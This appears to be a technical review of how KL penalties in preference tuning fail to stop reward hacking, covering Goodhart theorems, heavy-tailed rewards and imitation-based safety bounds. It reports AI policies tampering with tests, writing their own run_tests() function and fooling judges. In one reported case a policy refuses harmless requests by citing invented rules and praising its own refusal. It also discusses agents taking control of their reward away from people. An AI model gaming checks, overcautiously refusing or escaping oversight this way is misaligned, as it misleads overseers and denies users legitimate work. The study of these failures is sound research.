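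With a threshold of 0.5, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 and a $q$ of one in a billion, the proxy needs about 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons fall short by a factor of nearly 8,000. Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger requirement for the coding agent, of millions or billions of terabytes. That would follow if outcomes are raw data streams, almost none of which describe a working grid. But 2.3 billion bits is only about 0.3 gigabytes, and a reward model built on a pretrained language model may already have absorbed that much about human preferences from text.

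The theorem's most questionable assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so one outcome's reward gives no information about another's. But reward models are useful because they generalise. A second theorem allows some generalisation by dividing outcomes into groups whose members all have the same reward. There, $q$ is the chance of reaching the most attainable group instead of a single outcome. If a capable agent could reach some group half the time, the requirement in the example would drop to about 5 bits.

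Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalisation helps this much. They consider the case where outcomes in the same group are either all attainable or all unattainable, which leaves $q$ as small as before. But many groups that matter to people contain both kinds of outcome. A grid can keep running normally in countless ways that differ only in details of the logs, and an agent that cannot achieve one of them can usually achieve another. If groups of this kind share a reward, the case for an astronomical requirement is much weaker.

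The theorem also assumes that what people value is statistically independent of what is attainable, and that the agent knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed objective. Language models usually stop learning before deployment and may not maximise anything afterwards. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether models frozen in this way are safe, and suggest that continually updating the objective from human feedback could reduce the danger. The theorems alone therefore do not support their claim that the results cover any objective from current industrial training.

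Their last theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent limited by a KL penalty on its choice among policies, with the best uninformed policies as the reference. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some penalty strength for which the agent does better than the uninformed baseline. The proof uses the fact that, as the policy starts to move from the reference along the tilted path, true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward. If the covariance is positive, a small enough step must increase true reward.

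The theorem requires only that some of the reference policies are truly better than others, but it guarantees an improvement only for at least one proxy, and the proof uses one whose errors are pure noise. A proxy that is systematically wrong among ordinary responses could have a negative covariance with the true reward, and then even the first step would lower the true reward. The guaranteed gain may also be tiny, and the theorem does not identify the best penalty strength.

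The reference policies in the theorem are harmless because they are incompetent, but the reference model in preference tuning can already write code and make plans. Staying close to it limits how much tuning can change its behaviour, but does not keep its capabilities at a harmless level. A trainer would also have to find the right penalty strength by measuring true reward as the policy moves away. This is practical for summaries because going too far produces only a bad summary. It is not practical for an electricity grid, where a blackout could be the first sign that the policy has moved too far.

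## How can a policy exploit a faulty reward at little KL cost?

A policy can exploit a faulty reward with little KL divergence from the reference model if that model already produces the exploit occasionally. It can also do so if a few very rare outputs have proxy rewards so large that producing one in every 100,000 responses is enough to raise the average reward substantially. The first case is probably the more pressing problem today, because the reward models that researchers have measured mostly lack such extreme scores.

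### Hacks already in the reference model

Suppose a coding model has to write a program that passes some tests. One percent of the reference model's responses solve the problem, another 1 percent pass by tampering with the tests, and the rest fail. Always tampering requires a KL divergence from the reference model of only ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, and so does always solving the problem. With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty for either change is 0.46 units of reward. Tampering half the time requires only 1.6 nats.

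Suppose tampering and honest work are equally likely under the reference model. If they earn the same reward, the ideal policy produces them equally often. If tampering scores even slightly higher, a small $\beta$ can make it far more common than honest work. *GARDO* (2025) makes the same point about samples from diffusion models. When two samples are equally likely under the reference model, their relative probability under the ideal policy depends only on the proxy reward, so the policy can favor the worse one.

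With a yes-or-no reward, ideal penalised training leaves the share of hacks among the rewarded answers unchanged. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured how actual training departs from this baseline. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, which let them calculate the probability of each of the 100 two-digit answers at every step. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the wrong answer made up 12.8 percent of the model's accepted answers, averaged over problems.

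Without a KL penalty, that share could rise or fall. It fell to 2.5 percent when the reward accepted a different wrong answer for each problem. When the reward accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share ended at 16 percent on average, with individual runs between 2 and 56 percent. At a higher learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points. Because all the problems share one network, rewarding a wrong answer on one problem also makes that answer more probable on others, while training on problems where it is rejected makes it less probable. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems with the same accepted error no longer mattered.

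The penalty pulls the hacks' share of accepted answers back towards its starting value, which does harm if training would have lowered it. In the version with a separate wrong answer for each problem, a coefficient of 0.3 restored the original share and cut true accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. Most of this loss comes from the hacks, because at the original share a policy that gave only accepted answers would be right about 87 percent of the time. The rest comes from rejected answers that the policy still gives because the penalty is strong. The penalty helps when the reference model's mix of answers is better than the one training would otherwise reach. That was probably the case when the penalty stopped Ackermann and colleagues' model from learning to fool its judge.

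Li and colleagues planted the errors in their model, but natural errors can behave similarly. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write short programs. The reward came from a public benchmark with about three tests per task, and Zhang checked the programs with about 105 extra tests per task. In the main model's runs, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and an audit confirmed that 48 percent of these were wrong. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow between the first steps and step 400, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang used no KL penalty, but one would probably have given little protection, since making an already common output more likely adds very little KL divergence.

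Hacks that are rare in the reference model can also become common during training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with a loophole, using models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In one version, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, and the model could pass by writing that function itself. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses hack. Reaching that point requires a KL divergence of at least 1.6 nats if the reference model hacks in 1 percent of its responses, and at least 6.2 nats if it hacks in one in a million.

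But the initial hack rate did not determine the onset of frequent hacking, and some policies that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach it. Drawing more responses per problem brought the onset forward, plausibly because training found rare hacks sooner. Presenting easy problems first also tended to bring it forward. The team also designed problem orders and selected among them using a simulation of training. With the selected orders, the onset came almost twice as late on average as with ordinary ones. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has to move to hack frequently, but it does not measure how soon training will move it that far.

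### Rewards with heavy tails

The KL divergence also depends on how often the policy uses the hack. If one response has a large enough reward, a policy can raise its average reward even if it gives that response very rarely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for some rewards, this makes the KL divergence useless as a limit on this kind of exploitation.

Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that a response from the reference model has a proxy reward above $t$. The reward is heavy-tailed if $\bar F(t)$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. The theorem states that if the reward is heavy-tailed and has a finite average under the reference model, then for any target $M$ and any positive $\varepsilon$, there is a policy with an average proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference model below $\varepsilon$.

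To construct such a policy, pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of exceeding it to $c/t$, where $c$ is a constant. Keep the reference model's proportions among the responses above the threshold, and likewise among those below it. The responses above the threshold each score more than $t$, so together they add roughly $c$ or more to the average. The divergence satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

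Because the tail is heavy, the logarithm is eventually smaller than $at$ for any positive $a$, so the bound falls below $ac$. Since $a$ can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero as $t$ grows, while the gain in reward does not. With an exponential tail, $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$, the logarithm equals $t$, and the bound stays at $c$ however high the threshold is.

Suppose that under the reference model, the probability of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$ for $t$ of at least 1. The average reward is then 2, and a reward above a million occurs once in a trillion responses. Rewards above a million average 2 million, so raising their frequency to one in 100,000 adds about 20 to the average reward. The KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.00015 nats.

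| Reward threshold | Reference probability | Policy probability | KL in nats | Added average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 0.082 | 20 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00015 | 20 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.00000022 | 20 |
| 1 trillion | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.00000036 | 20,000 |

The result carries over to language models because a model that chooses one token at a time can, in principle, produce any distribution over whole responses. The result also means that the penalised objective has no maximum when the reward is heavy-tailed, however large the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is. The constant $Z$ in the tilted distribution is the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, which is infinite for every $\beta$ under such a reward.

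If the true reward has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference model can barely change it, as the square-root bound shows for Gaussian-like rewards. The policy then has an enormous proxy reward but is hardly better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The true reward stays about where it was, so the result need not be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. But if the true reward also has extreme values, such as those from rare disasters, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will stay there.

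The policy would also be hard to distinguish from the reference model. Hacks would make up one in 100,000 of its responses, so someone who read 10,000 responses would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no hacks.

The same failure can occur without any KL limit. Suppose a trainer keeps only responses with a proxy reward above some threshold. The proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the remaining responses falls back to the reference model's average, since almost all of them passed only because of an extreme error.

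### When light tails are enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove a converse for a proxy reward $V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is an error independent of $V$. If both have light tails and $V$ has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's average true reward without limit.

The tilted distribution gives a short argument for this. Tilting multiplies the probability of each response by

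$$e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}.$$

If $V$ and $X$ are independent under the reference model, they remain independent after tilting, because the tilting weight is a product of one factor for $V$ and one for $X$. The true reward then has the same distribution as it would with a perfect proxy and the same $\beta$. The error uses some of the KL budget but does no other harm. This argument holds for every $\beta$ only if the tails are thinner than any exponential, as a normal distribution's are. With an exponential tail, the tilted distribution does not exist when $\beta$ is too small.

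Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of −0.6. This could happen if the features that fool the reward model also make responses worse. Neither tail is heavy, but the optimal policy's true reward falls steadily as the penalty weakens. At a KL divergence of 8 nats, the proxy reward has risen by 6.4 points and the true reward has fallen by 0.5.

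An error can average zero at every level of true quality and still stop optimization from improving the true reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward $V$ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The highest proxy scores then go mostly to mediocre responses with large errors. The average true reward among the top-scoring responses tends to 1, not to zero as Kwa and colleagues say, because responses with a true reward close to 1 need slightly less error to reach the same score. Either way, the true reward stops rising, whereas with an independent error it would grow without limit.

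Kwa and colleagues accept that the independence assumption probably fails in practice. They think this explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality decline even though ordinary reward models appear to have light tails. Policies that score well through errors may pick up features that people dislike, which the theorem for independent errors rules out. They conclude that KL regularisation alone cannot account for how well preference tuning has worked so far.

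### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens with two reward models: an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. They then used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by a Llama chat model. The OpenAssistant model's rewards on random strings roughly followed a bell curve, as did Starling's rewards on Llama's texts. The shape of Starling's reward distribution on random strings was ambiguous. Llama's texts are the more relevant test because they resemble what a real reference model produces.

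Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the team also searched for high-scoring strings of 133 tokens, using an attack that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the reward. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for Llama's texts. But its log probability under Llama was −1,340 nats, or about −10 per token, nearly as low as that of a random string from Llama's vocabulary. A policy that produced this string 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and an average reward only 0.026 higher. If rewards were normally distributed, keeping only the best responses would raise the average by nearly five standard deviations at the same divergence.

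This is good evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a risk for that combination of models. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general, because the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings. A proxy reward can also be light-tailed when its error is not, although this would be unusual.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also say that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to attack Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, with a KL penalty coefficient of 1. The reward model received the policy's raw token IDs without the prompt, which let the policy find high-scoring strings that need not make sense as text. Under this attack, the rewards had a heavier upper tail than a bell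 curve. As the KL divergence grew, the Skywork reward kept rising, while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell.

The attack is a documented case of reward hacking under a KL penalty, but it does not show that the theorem's conditions hold. A reward distribution can have a heavier tail than a bell curve and still be too light-tailed for the theorem. The theorem also concerns rewards under the reference model, whereas the measured rewards came from policies that had already trained on the attack. The setup also differed from ordinary preference tuning, because the reward model did not receive the prompt and was given token numbers from another model's vocabulary.

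In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but greatly enlarges extreme scores. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these rewards, again with a coefficient of 1. The policy's score from a stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed as the divergence grew, even though its training reward generally kept increasing. Changing the scale of a reward model's scores can therefore make it much easier to over-optimise, even if it ranks responses exactly as before.

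### How far the heavy-tail theorem applies

The simplest defence is to bound the reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a response that the policy gives once in 100,000 times can change the average by at most 0.00002. The bound has to apply to each response. If it applies only to the average, a policy with heavy-tailed rewards can come close to the maximum score with almost no divergence. The penalty then discourages moving away from the reference model, and the true reward barely improves.

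Bounding the reward can cause errors too. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where real profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If its trainer clips the reward, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. A bound also doesn't stop the policy from exploiting a hack that the reference model already produces 1 percent of the time.

GRPO, which Zhang and colleagues used in both experiments, normally limits extreme rewards as a side effect of its normalisation. In a group of eight responses, the normalised reward can never exceed about 2.6, however high one response scores. A heavy-tailed reward therefore mostly changes how GRPO shares credit within a group, giving nearly all of it to the top response. This can still encourage hacking, but the normalised reward is bounded, unlike the reward the theorem describes.

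A model with a limited response length also has a finite number of possible responses, so its reward has a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues reply that a reward is heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it follows a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values. The worked example supports this. If we rule out all rewards above 10 million, raising the frequency of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 still adds about 18 to the average, instead of 20, at almost the same divergence.

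The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. When the objective has no maximum, many policies can score extremely well, and some of them may also have a high true reward. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow during training than that divergence shrinks to zero. Sampling is another obstacle, because a one-in-a-trillion response will almost certainly never appear in training unless earlier updates make it more common.

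They are less optimistic about training with a fixed KL budget. In their informal model, a policy can adjust the quality of its honest responses, the frequency of its hacks and the severity of each hack. Once the average reward is large, making hacks more severe raises reward far more than improving quality does, so the policy sacrifices quality to free up KL budget for hacking. They consider this outcome likely but do not prove it.

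### Hacking despite a penalty

A policy can hack a reward under a KL penalty even without extreme scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, policies hacked the reward at every KL coefficient tested, up to 0.1, although the judge could only give scores from 0 to 9. The judge was also fairly accurate by the usual tests. After training on about 164,000 examples, its agreement with a stronger judge was 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

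The penalty failed partly because its coefficients were small. GRPO normalises rewards, so even with a coefficient of 0.1, a reward one standard deviation higher offsets about 10 nats of KL divergence. A larger coefficient might have prevented the hacking, but it would also have restricted useful changes.

Larger judges of the same kind only delayed the problem, so the team tried judges that reason before giving a score. One resulting policy, trained from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, learned to refuse harmless requests. It cited an invented rule against the request and added a note praising its own refusal. The team read over 100 responses and found this strategy consistently, and the stronger judge gave it high scores. The policy also scored 89.6 percent on a public creative writing benchmark that used a different judge, above several leading models of the time.

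The runs with reasoning judges used no KL penalty, so they do not show whether one would have prevented this. Refusals are probably fairly common in a model that already declines harmful requests, so a policy could refuse far more often with only a few nats of KL divergence. The invented rules and self-praise would presumably have required more.

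## What if the reference model only imitates trusted behaviour?

If the reference model only imitates people we trust, a policy can stay close to the model and still do things those people would never do. Reference models are usually such imitations. InstructGPT's, for example, learned from responses that contractors wrote. The KL penalty measures the policy's distance from the model, not from the contractors we trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the gap between the model and the people it imitates becomes more dangerous as agents get better at finding reward, and that more training data barely narrows it.

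### Two small divergences and an infinite one

Their simplest example is a coin. Heads stands for a harmful action that the trusted people never take. The reference model, trained on limited data, gives heads 1 percent of the time, and so does the policy. The policy's divergence from the reference model is then zero, and the people's divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. But the policy's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action they never take. KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so two distributions can both be close to a third and still be far from each other. With a budget of 1 nat, the policy could give heads 36 percent of the time.

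If $\tau$ is the trusted people's behaviour, the policy's divergence from it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\tau}\Big].$$

The last term is the reference model's error, averaged over what the policy does. Imitation training instead raises the log probability of human examples, which amounts to minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, an average over what people do. If an imitator puts 1 percent of its probability on things no person would do, that adds only 0.01 nats to this divergence, however bad those things are. A policy trained for reward can then move towards those outputs.

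### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

The paper's main theorem shows that even an ideal imitator leaves such openings. This imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of prediction from the 1960s that covers every program that could be generating the data. A program $b$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-b}$, so shorter programs start with more weight, and Bayes' rule then shifts weight to the programs that predict well. Here the data are a long record of trusted people's actions and what followed, and the imitator predicts what those people would do next.

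Suppose an event $E$ has just happened for the first time. Let $U$ be the goal the agent is rewarded for, and let $K$ stand for complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something. For any target below the best achievable score, some policy beats the target with a divergence from the imitator of less than

$$\big(K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d\big)\,\ln 2 \ \text{ nats}$$

over the rest of the agent's life. The constant $d$ covers a small amount of fixed code. The number $u$ is the target multiplied by the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far, and a search for a good policy needs it to know when to stop. (The paper divides by log 2 where its proof supports multiplying, so its stated bound is looser.)

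For each program the imitator assigns weight to, the proof builds a twin that behaves identically until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy that beats the target and follows it. This takes $\Delta$ extra bits, so the twin starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight. The two make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so earlier data can't change the ratio of their weights. When $E$ happens, the twins together therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight, and they all predict the same reward-seeking actions. This means the imitator gives any sequence of those actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The log ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's is then at most $\Delta\ln 2$, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

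If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, the switch to seeking reward adds 69 nats of KL divergence, however long the policy goes on seeking reward and however safe the imitated people were. The policy can also copy the imitator until a suitable event occurs, which adds no KL divergence. The earlier example of 10,000 tokens at 0.01 nats each gives a budget of 100 nats, which is enough for this switch.

The theorem guarantees only high reward. To conclude that harm would follow, Cohen and colleagues must also assume that a capable agent acting in the real world can permanently get nearly maximal reward only by taking control of the reward away from people, which they consider fairly plausible. The theorem gives no reason to worry in cases where a very high score would be harmless.

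It also gives little reason to fear the imitator by itself. A set of hypotheses with a combined weight of $2^{-100}$ will practically never affect an action sampled from the imitator, but a policy trained for reward can learn to act as those hypotheses predict with a KL divergence of 69 nats from the imitator. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction. They reject the argument that an imitator might slip from "accomplish X as a human would" to "accomplish X optimally" because the second idea is simpler. They reply that a predictor has to explain its whole dataset, and that it would be cumbersome to explain the actions as human in most contexts but optimal in a few special ones. They add that no human has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world, so an advanced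 imitator could easily tell human behaviour from optimal behaviour.

### Why more data barely raises the safe budget

More human data makes the imitator better in familiar situations, but the theorem concerns unfamiliar ones. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in the last month of your life with the simplest one in your second month. As experience accumulates, new events take longer to describe, so switching to reward-seeking when one occurs requires a larger KL divergence, and the safe KL budget can rise. But they prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

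The proof needs only a count of the steps. Reaching step $T$ is always a new event, and that event is about as complex as the number $T$. However many steps have passed, some later step has a round number with a very short description.

Many of those numbers are too remote to matter in practice, but the next power of ten is always within a factor of ten, and its exponent is enough to describe it. Squaring the amount of data roughly doubles that exponent, which adds about one bit, or 0.7 nats.

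Cohen and colleagues say that, apart from this effect, their bound does not depend on the amount of data. They overlook the stopping number $u$, which has to be about as small as the probability of the entire history. Specifying a number of that size generally takes more information as the history grows, up to about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in its length. The bound may therefore rise faster than they suggest, but still only logarithmically.

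### The teacher that stopped talking

To see whether anything similar happens in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and was also the teacher's reference model. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

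They could not make the usual fixed penalty work. When the agent found a strategy with high reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. So they built a policy network with a hard KL budget for the whole conversation. At each token, the network sets how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixes the network's distribution with Mixtral's to match that amount. They ran three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned to get much less reward than the others.

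With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5 each. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, so that more replies, and therefore more rewards, fitted into 256 tokens. A budget of 10 nats was too small for it to change the spacing or ensure that the student stayed silent. It still used almost all of that budget to move towards silence, with moderate success.

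Much of the KL penalty came from the first few turns. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral predicts more of them, so continuing adds almost nothing to the penalty. The policy in the theorem's proof is similar in that it incurs a single penalty for switching, then behaves in a way the imitator is likely to continue.

The team then retrained the agents on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets, which halved the budget per token. The share of empty turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, although a smaller budget per token might be expected to make the teacher behave more like Mixtral.

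GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts from the two kinds of agent and from untuned Mixtral. The table shows how often it chose the first of each pair, with error margins of 2 to 5 points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

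If a policy always behaves in some way and stays within 10 nats of the reference model, the reference model must behave that way in at least one in $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". From this rough calculation, they guess that the agent is probably more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral learned from, but they did not measure the distance. Web text may include blank forms and broken transcripts. If Mixtral learned silence from those, it imitated its data accurately, but the data were never trusted behaviour.

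The researchers say their experiment confirms only part of the theory. Reward training steered an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely produce. That behaviour was silence, which is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, so the experiment does not show that near-optimal policies are simple in general. The result was bad but not catastrophic, and the researchers consider both Mixtral and their training too weak to test the theorem directly.

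### From ideal induction to real networks

Solomonoff induction cannot run on any computer. The twins in the proof can search through possible plans without limit, but a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it cannot contain such a search. Silence added little KL divergence because Mixtral could easily predict the next empty turn. An elaborate plan to escape human control might add some at every step, because the reference model could not predict where the plan was going. At 0.1 nats per step, 1,000 steps would add 100 nats.

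That protection could weaken as reference models become better at recognising and continuing a plan. Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites more recent research on the simplicity bias of large networks. This makes the theorem relevant to real systems, but nobody has shown that a network gives reward-seeking behaviour anything like the probability the theorem requires. The theorem is better read as a warning about how imitators may change as they become more careful than as an estimate of a safe budget for today's models.

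### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy keeps the KL constraint but replaces the reference model with the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by their current weight. It keeps each hypothesis whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

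Suppose two hypotheses are equally plausible. One gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 70, 30 and 0 percent, and the other gives 60, 30 and 10. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages them and gives C a probability of 5 percent, which a reward-seeking policy could exploit. The cautious imitator gives A 60 percent, B 30 percent and C 0 percent, and asks for help the remaining 10 percent of the time.

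This restores the guarantee if the people's true behaviour $\tau$ stays among the plausible hypotheses, which it very probably does. Let $w$ be its weight before any data. After data $x$, the inverse of its weight is

$$\frac{1}{w(\tau\,|\,x)} = \frac{\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(x)}{w\,\tau(x)},$$

where the sum runs over all hypotheses $\nu$. If the data really come from $\tau$, the expected value of this ratio never rises from one step to the next. By a standard inequality, a non-negative quantity of this kind that starts at $1/w$ has a chance of at most $\alpha/w$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. So with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, the weight of $\tau$ stays above $\alpha$ forever. That keeps it in the plausible set, because no combined weight can exceed 1. Setting $\alpha$ to a hundredth of $w$ gives 99 percent confidence.

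As long as $\tau$ is in the set, the lowest probability in the set cannot be higher than the one $\tau$ gives. If $\nu_\alpha$ is the cautious imitator, then $\nu_\alpha \le \tau$ for every action, and for every policy

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi}{\nu_\alpha}\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi}{\tau}\Big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau).$$

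A policy within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the people. The earlier bound on unsafe behaviour then applies with the people's failure rate, and the policy cannot do anything they would never do.

### The price in questions and computation

A policy that never asks for help uses up its budget wherever the hypotheses disagree. In the example, the cautious imitator's probabilities add up to 0.9, so a policy that always acts diverges from it by at least $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.105 nats, at every such step. A budget of 10 nats runs out within 95 of these steps. If the hypotheses agree on nothing, the divergence is immediately infinite, so the policy needs to be able to stop or ask for help.

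Asking does become rarer. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, and there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \;\le\; |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big).$$

The sum is finite, so the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, but the upper bound on the sum can be enormous. In the paper's test, an imitator learned to choose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agent. It had about half a million hypotheses and an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$, for which the formula gives a bound of about $2\times10^{50}$. In practice, it asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and did so for roughly 4 percent of the recommendations. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

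That test used a small, known list of hypotheses that included the true one. Real people's behaviour may not exactly match any hypothesis. A designer also has to estimate $w$ to choose $\alpha$, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for estimating it.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a further problem in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a forum post about the method. Some hypotheses might predict people perfectly until a critical moment and then recommend something harmful. If fully describing a person takes a trillion bits, Christiano would not be surprised if the true hypothesis needed 100 bits more than an effective harmful one. Harmful hypotheses could then outweigh the true one by a factor of $2^{100}$, and asking a number of questions proportional to that factor would be unworkable.

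michaelcohen, the first author of both papers, replied that the true hypothesis is probably the simpler one, because a harmful one has to compute the truth as well as decide when to depart from it. One question also interrupts every hypothesis that misbehaves at the same moment. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines, and that competent harmful hypotheses would avoid moments when others were likely to give them away. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a scheme that needs fewer questions. Christiano accepted it for people who behave deterministically, but noted that an efficient system probably runs one hypothesis most of the time, so that running many could multiply the cost of every action. Nobody in the exchange could measure how much harmful hypotheses weigh, and the cost of the remedy depends on that.

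### The price in novelty

A policy tied this closely to people also has less room to surpass them. This was the main objection from commenters in a thread on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong. One wrote that the plan works until you want an AI to do something you could not do yourself. Another argued that we can often judge results even when we could not have chosen the steps. A person can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria even if it took steps no person would have chosen.

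Cohen and colleagues concede much of this. They expect performance that is "decently superhuman" but not the best possible. The budget allows some improvement on people. For example, a policy that chose the better of two human-like options at each of 100 steps would diverge from human behaviour by only about 19 nats. But the budget still rules out unfamiliar methods that no plausible hypothesis about people would produce, including both dangerous methods and cures.

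### Several models in place of many hypotheses

Nobody yet knows how to run the cautious imitator at the scale of a language model, so the 2024 paper has no experiment with it. A few separately trained models might serve as a substitute. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a practical algorithm that generates responses this way. It draws a response from one of $k$ models chosen at random and computes the response's probability under each model. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these values divided by the average of all $k$. After $R$ rejections, it returns no answer.

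In each round, the chance of producing a given response is then the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models assign to it, which is no higher than the average over the $s$ safest models. Over $R$ rounds, the chance of an unsafe response is at most $R$ times the average rate of unsafe responses from those $s$ models. Suppose two of three models give an unsafe response one time in a million and an attacker controls the third. With $s=2$ and $R=10$, the combined system gives an unsafe response at most one time in 100,000.

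With $s=1$, the algorithm uses the lowest probability, as the cautious imitator does. A policy penalised against that minimum would stay within its KL budget of every model in the group. But this helps only if at least one model never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do, and models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such a group where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

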